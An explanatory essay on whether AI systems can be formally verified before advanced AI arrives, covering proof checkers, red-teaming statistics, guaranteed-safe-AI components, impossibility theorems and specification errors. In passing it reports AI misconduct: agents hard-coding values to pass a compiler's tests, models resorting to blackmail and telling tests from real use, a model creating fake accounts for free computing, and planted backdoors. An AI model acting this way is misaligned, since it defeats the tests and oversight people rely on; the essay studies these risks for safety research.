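# Whether formally verified AI systems are feasible before advanced AI arrives, and what they would require

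## What it means to prove a computer system safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written specification in every case that a mathematical model of the system covers. Engineers use it where a single error can do serious damage. The consultancy Thoughtworks cites as examples Amazon Web Services, whose engineers check the designs of distributed databases this way, and Microsoft, whose Project Everest produced verified components for secure internet connections. Cade Metz wrote in *The New York Times* in autumn 2026 that experts can verify software by hand, but that it takes them years.

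Some AI researchers want the same kind of proof for AI systems, and a few think nothing weaker is enough for the most capable ones. Whether that is feasible before advanced AI arrives depends on how soon it arrives, what one tries to prove, and about which part of the system. The concepts involved are older than modern AI, and a seven-line program is enough to introduce them.

### A proof about every case

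Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating the process on what remains. The program keeps two positions, low and high, which enclose the part of the list left to search.

```
low = 0, high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if list[mid] < key: low = mid + 1
    else if list[mid] > key: high = mid - 1
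    else: answer mid
answer "absent"
```

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For this program, it could require that, for every sorted list and every key, the program stop, never read outside the list, and return a position that holds the key, or "absent" if no position does.

The proof rests on the claim that, throughout the run, if the key is in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start because low and high enclose the entire list. If the middle entry is smaller than the key, every entry before it is too small as well, because the list is sorted, so moving low past the middle discards no possible match. If the middle entry is larger than the key, high can move below it for the same reason. The program never reads outside the list, because the average of two positions lies between them. It also stops, because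 every pass removes at least the middle position. If nothing remains between low and high, the key is not in the list, so "absent" is the right answer.

That argument covers lists of every length and content, which no amount of testing can do. A program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The same limit on testing applies to a binary-search quiz in Communications of the ACM, where one failing input is enough to show that a version is wrong but showing that it is right takes an argument.

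The gap between testing and proof widens when whoever writes the program can see the tests. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) discusses a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, but de Moura says it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite. He argues that a sufficiently adversarial author can fit a program to any fixed set of tests. He still regards testing as a complement to proof because it takes little effort and catches errors that nobody thought to look for.

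### Correct over the integers, wrong on the machine

The programmer Jon Bentley proved a binary search of this kind correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program contained a bug. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same bug, which remained there for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

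The fault is in the line that computes the midpoint. In a list of two billion entries with the key in the upper half, the first midpoint is 999,999,999, so low moves to 1,000,000,000 while high stays at 1,999,999,999. Their average is about 1.5 billion, which is a valid position. But the program adds the two numbers before halving, and their sum, 2,999,999,999, exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The sum wraps around to −1,294,967,297, and the program halves it and tries to read entry number −647,483,648. In Java the program crashes at that point; in C the consequences are unpredictable. The bug can occur in lists of more than roughly a billion entries, which hardly anyone in the 1980s could have imagined.

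There is no mistake in the proof. The average of two integers does lie between them. The proof is about a model, meaning a mathematical description of the system, in which integers have no upper limit, and the program ran on a machine where they do. (AI developers also use "model" for a trained network, such as the one behind a chatbot. The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

Current verification tools show this dependence. *Binary Search Variants*, a 2026 paper, reports that Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts many binary searches but rejects the usual midpoint calculation, (low + high)/2, when the program must guarantee that the sum fits in 32 bits. The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* describes a similar test with Gobra, a verifier for the Go language. With overflow checking on, Gobra flags the faulty line and accepts the replacement, low + (high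 − low)/2. But if the list has 2³¹ entries, the same corrected code passes under Gobra's default assumption about the machine's integer width and fails when the user specifies 32 bits.

Bloch concluded that a programmer must test even a program with a proof. One could equally conclude that the model should include the machine's limits, which verifiers can now do. But someone has to know which limits matter. Bloch's first fix for C relied on behaviour that the 1999 C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out. A model can also leave out a whole aspect of the machine. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves that its code computes what the published standards require, but the proofs do not cover side channels, such as the time a computation takes, from which an attacker may be able to work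 out a secret key.

### Provers, checkers and what remains to trust

Finding a proof and checking one are different jobs. The prover, which can be a person, a program or an AI, searches for the proof. The proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. If the checker works, the prover can be unreliable, because the checker will reject any bad proof. The cryptography team could therefore hand most of its proof work to AI agents without trusting their output. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a way of programming based on this division of labour, called "vericoding", in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and the human runs the checker.

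Much of this work now happens in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that de Moura started in 2013. Its core, the kernel, only checks fully spelled-out proofs, so errors in the surrounding automation do not threaten the soundness of the whole, according to the Lean language reference. De Moura wants such a kernel to be a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely. By June 2026, Lean users had produced more than 270,000 machine-checked theorems, according to slides from Lean (2026), and outside programmers had written several independent kernels, so that one can catch another's mistakes.

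Even a checked proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on verifying open-source libraries, includes in this base the exact theorem statements, the proof checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker relies on. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that even the well-known proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, assumes that the hardware is correct and that the specification captures what people wanted.

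A true theorem can still mislead. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had an AI agent rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove, for data under a gigabyte, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for a program that copies its input and compresses nothing, though the project proved other properties too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes set an AI agent to attack the result with about 106 million automated test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the part that unpacks archives, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The memory error arose because adding 24 bytes to an enormous requested size made the sum wrap round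 to a tiny one, which is the same mistake as in the binary-search example, but inside the trusted base.

The checker can fail as well. De Moura's claim that "A proof cannot be gamed" holds for an ideal checker, but it was false of Lean's for part of 2026. On 28 July Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program pass off any statement as a theorem, even under the strictest checking procedure then available. The independent checker nanoda had a different bug, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another way to get a false theorem accepted, through an optional shortcut that adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The developers fixed that problem too.

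None of this should worry someone who honestly tries to prove something and wants protection from mistakes. It matters more when an AI writes the proof. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends the same precautions for both. Using a small checker and several independent ones makes it much harder for a false proof to be accepted, but not impossible.

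### What changes with a neural network

Every line of binary search has a purpose that its author can state, and the proof relies on those purposes, including what the variables low and high represent. A neural network has very little code of this kind. The program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and the same program could run a network that translates French or one that plays chess. The two networks differ in the content of those lists, which in large networks run to billions of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to get better scores on examples. The result is still an exact mathematical function, so one can in principle prove theorems about it, but its parts don't come labelled with the purposes that an ordinary proof starts from.

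A neural network also comes without a specification. Developers use training for tasks they cannot write down as rules, such as recognising a face or answering a question helpfully. The training examples and scoring stand in for a definition of success, but like tests, they cover only a sample of cases. Anyone who wants a proof must therefore write the specification first, and nobody has one for "does no harm". Tegmark hopes to avoid part of this difficulty by having AI systems export what they have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export.

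The phrase "formally verified AI system" can refer to several different achievements. It may mean that someone has verified the ordinary code around the neural network, such as the operating system and the access controls. It may mean a theorem about the network itself, such as a proof that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. It may mean that each action needs a proof of compliance with a rule before it takes effect, as Erik Meijer (2026) demands of AI agents in *Return of the Theorem*. Or it may mean a proof that the system's effects on the world stay within safe limits, which requires a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions change them. Achieving one of these does not necessarily achieve the others. For example, an operating system that has been proved correct can still run a dangerous network.

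### Two readings of "advanced AI"

The deadline is ambiguous too. "Advanced AI" can mean AI that can do nearly all expert non-physical work, from law to engineering design, or AI that can carry out AI research without people. An AI could master AI research while still failing at much other expert work, so the two milestones could be years apart. An automated researcher might also speed up progress on the remaining work, and it could presumably work on proofs as well as on more capable successors. Whether verification can be ready in time therefore depends on which milestone is meant, since a method that needs another ten years could be ready for one and too late for the other.

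## Deciding whether proof is needed and what should be proved

Proving software correct takes experts years, so anyone who asks AI developers for proofs has to explain why tests are not enough. Two papers with overlapping authors make the case most directly. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can guarantee that people will stay in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect eventually to beat the best humans at hacking, persuasion and designing molecules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is slightly less strict. It calls for a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

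Advocates of formal verification argue, roughly, that tests only sample a system's behaviour, that a capable system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and that some failures are final, so nobody could learn from them. They conclude that a developer of such a system needs an argument that covers the untested cases. Each step is partly right, but the conclusion also relies on an unstated premise, that only a formal guarantee could cover those cases.

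### What a clean test result is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong the evidence is when red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, finds none.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100. Its chance of answering n independent prompts without a harmful answer is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A clean run of that length is good evidence that the true rate is under 1%. For the same confidence about a rate of one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 prompts, and for one in 100,000 they need 299,572. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Yet even at a rate of one in 100,000, a service that answers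 100 million requests a day would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

Even these figures overstate how much the tests show, because they assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will send. Test authors often write many variants of one template. If a suite of 520 prompts is made up of families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, the suite carries about as much information as 153 independent prompts. A clean result on one kind of prompt also puts no limit on the rate of harm on another kind, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a million safe miles by self-driving cars are weak evidence about the future if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to automated cars.

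Kaur argues against people who conclude that tests are worthless. For common harms, existing suites are large enough. Each attempt by a skilled attacker can also provide far more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable increase ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to give equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But testers only know the 90% figure if they have tried the campaign on a model that certainly has the dangerous capability, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports such a figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that red-team results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get and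 how many rounds of attack they make.

So the premise about sampling holds only for rare harms. Even a rare harm does not necessarily require proof if people can recover from it, because use by millions of people provides the large sample that testing could not, and the developer can fix the problems that appear.

### Models that can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way after the test as during it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model without one, however many prompts are used. They cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals came into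 conflict, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the more extreme possibility that whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

Perfect concealment is an assumption, though, and current models often fall short of it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity challenges, such as setting up fake accounts to get free computing power. It also says that the evaluation was very unlikely to have found every relevant kind of misbehaviour. Both sides can use this result, since testing found serious misbehaviour but probably not all of it.

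Seth and Sankarapu propose evidence from inside the model, rather than formal proof, as the remedy. One source is linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. In experiments they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is much better than watching behaviour alone, but the result is still statistical and comes from scenarios that researchers constructed. Seth and Sankarapu say such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own. They also limit their complaint to high-consequence claims. They think behavioural tests are sufficient to show that a model has some capability or that its bias stays within limits.

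### Failures that nobody can undo

Both papers on proof address the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the reasons for expecting conflict with advanced AI: people struggle to specify what they want, a system may not adopt the goals it was trained to pursue, and greater intelligence is a large advantage in a conflict. They say little about irreversibility, which also requires the system to have enough reach to make its advantage permanent.

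One argument for proving AI systems safe compares them with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the demand for theory more than the demand for proof. Engineers made bridges safer without machine-checked theorems, and society can tolerate a small failure rate because it can rebuild a bridge.

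How far the premise applies also depends on what a developer chooses to build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates autonomy, generality and intelligence, and notes that developers have many ways to limit each. A self-driving car that outperforms every human driver is autonomous and intelligent, but it poses a negligible risk of escaping human control because it can only drive. Most tasks do not need a system that is high on all three, and the argument from irreversible failure is much weaker for systems that are not.

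### Could layers of weaker safeguards be enough?

The rival view is that evaluation, monitoring, restricted access and a way to shut the system down can together do what none of them can do alone. How much combining them helps depends on whether they fail independently. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss only one in a million. But an intelligent attacker looks for attacks that defeat both. If one attack in 10,000 does, the combined failure rate is a hundred times higher than the independent estimate. The main question is whether anyone can show that the safeguards fail independently against a system that may be cleverer than the people who built them, and trying to answer it runs into the same limits on testing.

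Proof also has gaps, because the formal model may leave something out, the specification may be wrong, and the trusted base may contain a bug. Comparing proof with layered safeguards therefore means comparing two sets of assumptions. The advantage of proof is that people must write down most of its assumptions, so others can challenge them.

Tegmark and Omohundro's slogan, "the only path", is easier to defend when read literally. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is safe, and they claim that proof is the only way to be sure, which is close to true by definition. They go further in writing that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a vulnerability. This is a prediction that attackers will become good enough to find any vulnerability that exists. It doesn't follow logically from the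 lack of a proof, since a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

Dalrymple and colleagues are less absolute in practice. They recommend a portfolio that includes both proofs and cheap tests, along with "defence in depth" (several layers of protection). The argument for proof is strongest for a general, autonomous system with access to something it could use to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological laboratory, and is weak for a chatbot with no access to tools.

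### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes that each combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Unlike the proof checker in Lean, this verifier has to produce the evidence as well as check it, and the evidence may be a bound on a probability.

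One of their examples is an AI system that screens the sequences sent to a DNA synthesiser. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen or a toxic substance. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI system checks whether the risk from a sequence stays below a conservative limit.

There are many ways to build each component, and the paper ranks them by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranking does not reflect how likely they are to work.

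| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, fully audited by human experts | 5: no world model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: a panel of people judging by intuition | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |
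| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |

For the DNA synthesiser, a low-level specification would be a neural network that predicts whether a sequence is dangerous, with a few biologists reviewing its predictions and some trial orders to test whether it misses anything. At the middle level, experts would audit explicit models of how a sequence produces a protein and how that protein causes illness. The highest-level specification would have to settle every question about which biological research is worth its risks, and nobody knows how to do that.

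The levels also interact, because the choice of specification affects how much of a world model is needed. The rule "the control software never sends the machine a sequence that is on this list" is a modest specification, at about level 3, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. But it needs no world model, since whether a sequence is on the list does not depend on biology. "Never make anything that causes an epidemic" is a far better rule, but whether the system follows it depends completely on biology.

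For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is still a search, but it has a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered so far. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for machine-checked proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

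A high-level verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37%. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof does not show that it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in their abstract that the approach is necessary, but concede in their discussion that there may be another route to such guarantees. Researchers could translate a network's behaviour into readable rules and prove things about those rules, without a separate world model. They suspect this will often be harder. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well, and a description of the world may likewise be simpler than a description of a system that acts skilfully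 in it.

### Four claims about one DNA synthesiser

A proof can be about the ordinary software, the network, a single action or the effect on the world. These differ greatly, as the same synthesiser example shows.

| What someone proves | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software is correct | Only authorised accounts can place an order | Break-ins through bugs in the verified code | An authorised AI ordering a pathogen |
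| The network has a property | The screening network flags every sequence within three letters of a known pathogen | Small disguises of known pathogens | Larger changes, and pathogens nobody has listed |
| An action obeys a rule | This order contains no listed sequence | That violation, whoever placed the order and why | Harm the rule doesn't mention, and orders that are dangerous only in combination |
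| The effect on the world is acceptable | The chance that this order leads to an outbreak is below a stated limit | The harm itself, by every route in the world model | Routes missing from the world model |

Claims further down the table are closer to what people care about, but they also depend on more assumptions. A login rule is easy to state, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, and one can imagine a complete proof that a system follows it. Proving a limit on the probability of an outbreak requires a model of biology and of what customers do with the DNA.

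Unlike a proof about the software or the network, a proof about an action holds no matter what produced the action. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that even an AI nobody understands can supply a proof with each action it recommends. The weak point is combinations of actions, since three orders may each pass a rule and still make something dangerous together, unless the rule covers a customer's whole order history.

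The argument that proof is necessary is based on the risk of irreversible harm, so strictly it requires proving a claim about effects on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting more modestly, by securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories against attack by AI, and then the chips that run AI, along with the factories and supply chains that produce them. Most of that work would involve proving claims about software, hardware and permitted actions. Such proofs could close particular routes to catastrophe, and they would be useful even if nobody ever proved safety in general. But they would not provide the guarantee that the argument requires.

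### Rice's theorem, and why one program can still have a proof

Some critics think the whole project is mathematically impossible. They usually start from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 about properties of the answers a program gives to its inputs, rather than of its code or inner workings. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or no program has.

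No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain forbidden message. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could build a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the message. The new program prints the message exactly when Q stops, so the algorithm would also decide, for every program, whether it stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

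Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program anyone could write, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, the theorem covers the property of finding the key in every sorted list that contains it, and a one-paragraph proof shows that binary search has this property. People who want a proof also get to choose the program. They can write loops that clearly terminate and put a check before each dangerous operation, and if a design is too hard to prove things about, they can try another.

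A checker can avoid the theorem's limit in a similar way if it is allowed to return "not proved". It then accepts only programs that come with a valid proof and rejects the rest. Some of the rejected programs will be safe, which makes the checker less useful, but it never has to accept an unsafe program.

### A verifier whose users know more than it can report

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate and trusted and also reason at human level. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

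To see why, let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and assume for simplicity that A always gives an answer. Now consider this program.

```
program G:
    if A answers "G always stops": loop forever
    else: stop
```

If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this that G stops, but A cannot report it. Retraining A to handle G produces a new system with its own version of G. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to randomised systems, to planning, and to whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

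They also prove a version with a time limit, which matters because real computers are finite. For any number of steps T, some program has a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but an accurate and trusted system must run for nearly T steps before it can report this.

The theorem limits what A can certify about other programs, but it does not stop anyone from proving that A itself is safe. The human's advantage comes from being free to assume that A is accurate. A verifier that answers "don't know" about G is behaving as its users should want, and if it guards a laboratory, the result is that one program is refused. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs that refer to the AI judging them may not be so rare once AI systems are general-purpose.

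### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the broadest claim, that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. The argument draws on Rice's theorem and two other results. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite system, although the search may take impossibly long.

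The new part concerns AI that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita assumes an upgrade rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the upgrade leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof is correct, and it applies Rice's theorem to a new property. But it does not support the paper's conclusion that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

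A small counterexample shows why. Suppose programs take and return whole numbers, and call a program safe if it returns 0 for input 0. Each upgrade adds the program's output for 1 to its output for 0, leaves its output for 1 unchanged, and raises every other output by one. This rule can make a safe program unsafe. For example, a safe program that returns 1 for input 1 will return 1 for input 0 after the upgrade. (A program that never returns anything is unsafe and stays unsafe, which the theorem also requires.) But a program that starts by returning 0 for every input will stay safe through every upgrade, because each upgrade adds zero to its output for 0. A one-line induction proves this, even though the program's outputs for 2 and above never stop changing.

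The preprint makes a similar mistake about verifiers. It proves that any check which looks at behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and accepts whatever behaves well there, will pass some system that misbehaves elsewhere. This is true of tests, but the preprint claims that every verifier which finishes in finite time must work this way. The proof of binary search is a counterexample, because it covers every list without running the program on any of them. The result therefore supports using proofs rather than relying on tests alone. The claim that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI also fails, because a small checker can check a proof from a far more capable prover.

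### Guardrails that have to interpret language

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a different impossibility proof, about the guardrails that AI companies use to block harmful output. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he proves that however many guardrails a company adds, at least one prompt will get past all of them. The proof builds on Gödel's theorems and does not show attackers how to find that prompt.

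No prompt can get past a guardrail that blocks every output, so the result presumably concerns guardrails that must let useful answers through and decide what a text means. People can disguise a harmful request in ordinary language in endless ways. These disguises don't work on a check that compares a DNA order with a fixed list, because the check doesn't interpret meaning. However, the list doesn't cover new pathogens.

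Vassilev recommends a version of the layered view, in which red teams keep looking for new adversarial prompts, developers keep updating the guardrails, and organisations prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is for a new attack to require more resources than attackers have. This is sensible for fraud or data theft, but much less reassuring if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

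### Where the theorems still bite

The impossibility results matter most when someone tries to verify a system that nobody designed for verification. Rice's theorem does not make questions about a trained language model undecidable if its input and output have a fixed maximum length, because the model then performs a finite calculation. But checking every input is infeasible, since a model that accepts 1,000 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Any proof has to use some structure in the network that makes most of those cases unnecessary to check, and training is not designed to produce such structure.

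They matter again when a verified checker has to judge whatever programs an AI writes. The checker must reject some safe programs, and how many it rejects depends on how hard the AI tries to write programs with simple proofs. If an AI modifies itself, either the original proof must cover every permitted change, or each new version must wait for its own proof before it runs.

Gödel also showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so at some point people have to trust the logic itself as part of the trusted base. In practice this is a minor worry compared with ordinary bugs in the checker.

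The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises a more practical doubt. He expects, though he has not proved it, that one could prove a real-world AGI would keep to its goals only for a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computing power. He also warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes. For a DNA synthesiser, the concern about physics seems remote, but the one about computing power still seems relevant. No theorem about arbitrary programs can settle it, because the computing power needed depends on how complicated the specification and the world model have to be.

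## Writing the specification and the model of the world

Suppose the owner of a DNA synthesiser wants its reaction chamber never to overheat. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that a wish in ordinary language has no formal meaning to check a system against. Somebody therefore has to translate it. An engineer might pick a quantity (T, the temperature of the liquid), a limit (50 °C) and a period (from switching on to switching off). The specification is then T(t) ≤ 50 at every time t in that period.

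To prove it, the engineer needs some facts about the machine. Suppose the liquid starts at room temperature, and a controller reads the temperature once a second and runs the heater for the next second only if the reading is 45 °C or less. The sensor is wrong by at most 1 degree, the heater adds at most 2 degrees a second, and leftover heat adds at most 1 degree after the heater goes off. So the liquid is at 46 °C or less whenever the controller turns the heater on, and at 48 °C or less a second later. Leftover heat can then raise it to at most 49 °C, which is below the limit.

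"Do no harm" is much harder to translate. A piece of viral DNA may go to a vaccine developer or to a terrorist, and refusing the vaccine developer can also lead to deaths. Even saying that an order caused a death requires saying what would have happened without it, which takes a model of the customer and everyone the customer deals with. A precise substitute such as "no order leads to more than ten deaths within a year" permits slower or smaller harms. In a comment on Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, suggested that readers try to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt studies how to spread engineered genes through wild populations.

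Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies to this kind of objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Developers can define the task, separately list the states the system must stay out of, and look for a plan that completes the task without entering them. The list turns part of "do no harm" into limits like the one on temperature, but it covers only harms somebody thought of. Ammann also accepts that formally specifying safety seems intractable for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended.

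### Precise specifications that are wrong

A proof checker cannot detect a wrong specification, because it only checks the program against that specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI makes this gap more dangerous because developers now accept code they have hardly read.

One common fault in specifications is a missing requirement. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* gives a sample test for a sorting function, which runs the function on many random lists and checks that no item in the result is larger than the next. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass, because the test doesn't check that the result contains the items from the original list. A rule for the synthesiser could fail in the same way. DNA normally has two strands, and each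 determines the other. If the rule only forbids printing the sequences on a list of pathogens, a customer can order the opposite strand and reconstruct the listed one from it, even if a flawless proof shows that the machine follows the rule.

A specification can also be faulty because a useless program satisfies it. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result be in both lists, and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list meets both requirements, so a program that always returns an empty list would be provably correct. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" fixes this, because an element is then in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Safety rules are especially prone to this fault. For example, a synthesiser that never prints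 anything satisfies a rule against printing pathogens, so a separate rule must require it to do its job.

When an AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, and nobody reviews them, it can repeat the same misreading in all three. For example, a user might ask an AI to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, meaning that it should drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. The AI may instead keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. If the AI writes that reading into the specification, the checker will accept the proof, and only the user can tell that anything is wrong. Tegmark's team has to check for such misreadings in the specification for the verified version of the messaging app Signal that he describes in *Provably Safe AI*.

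Lahiri proposes measuring specifications before anyone writes the program, using inputs with known correct outputs. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all the correct outputs, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. For example, a program that finds the elements shared by [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should return [2, 3]. Suppose we try four wrong answers, which are the empty list, [2], [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3]. GPT-4's specification rejects only the last two, so its completeness is 50%. In the evaluation that this example comes from, automated measures of this kind exposed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed.

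Asking the user well-chosen questions can also help. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the rate at which they correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Lahiri says that most results so far concern self-contained benchmark problems. Both methods are harder to apply to safety specifications about biology, because they need cases in which somebody knows the right answer, and nobody can release pathogens to find out which ones cause an epidemic.

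### What goes into a world model

The facts about the sensor, the heater and the leftover heat form a small world model. A larger one has to describe the possible states of the surroundings, where the system may start, what each of its actions does, how things change on their own, what the sensors report, and what other people might do.

The heater model allows any rise of up to 2 degrees a second without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call non-determinism. The proof covers the worst of these rises. The model can be inexact as long as it includes everything the real heater can do. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

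Many models need probabilities as well. Suppose that random memory errors make the synthesiser skip its check for listed pathogens on at most one order in a million, whatever the order contains. Nobody knows how likely the next customer is to be an attacker. One could guess one in 1,000 and claim that a listed pathogen gets through at most once in a billion orders, but the claim would then be only as good as the guess. The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities. The model then contains a whole set of probability distributions, here one for every possible mix of honest customers and attackers, and the guarantee must hold for each of them:

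maximum, over every distribution P in the set, of P(a listed pathogen gets through on one order) ≤ 10⁻⁶

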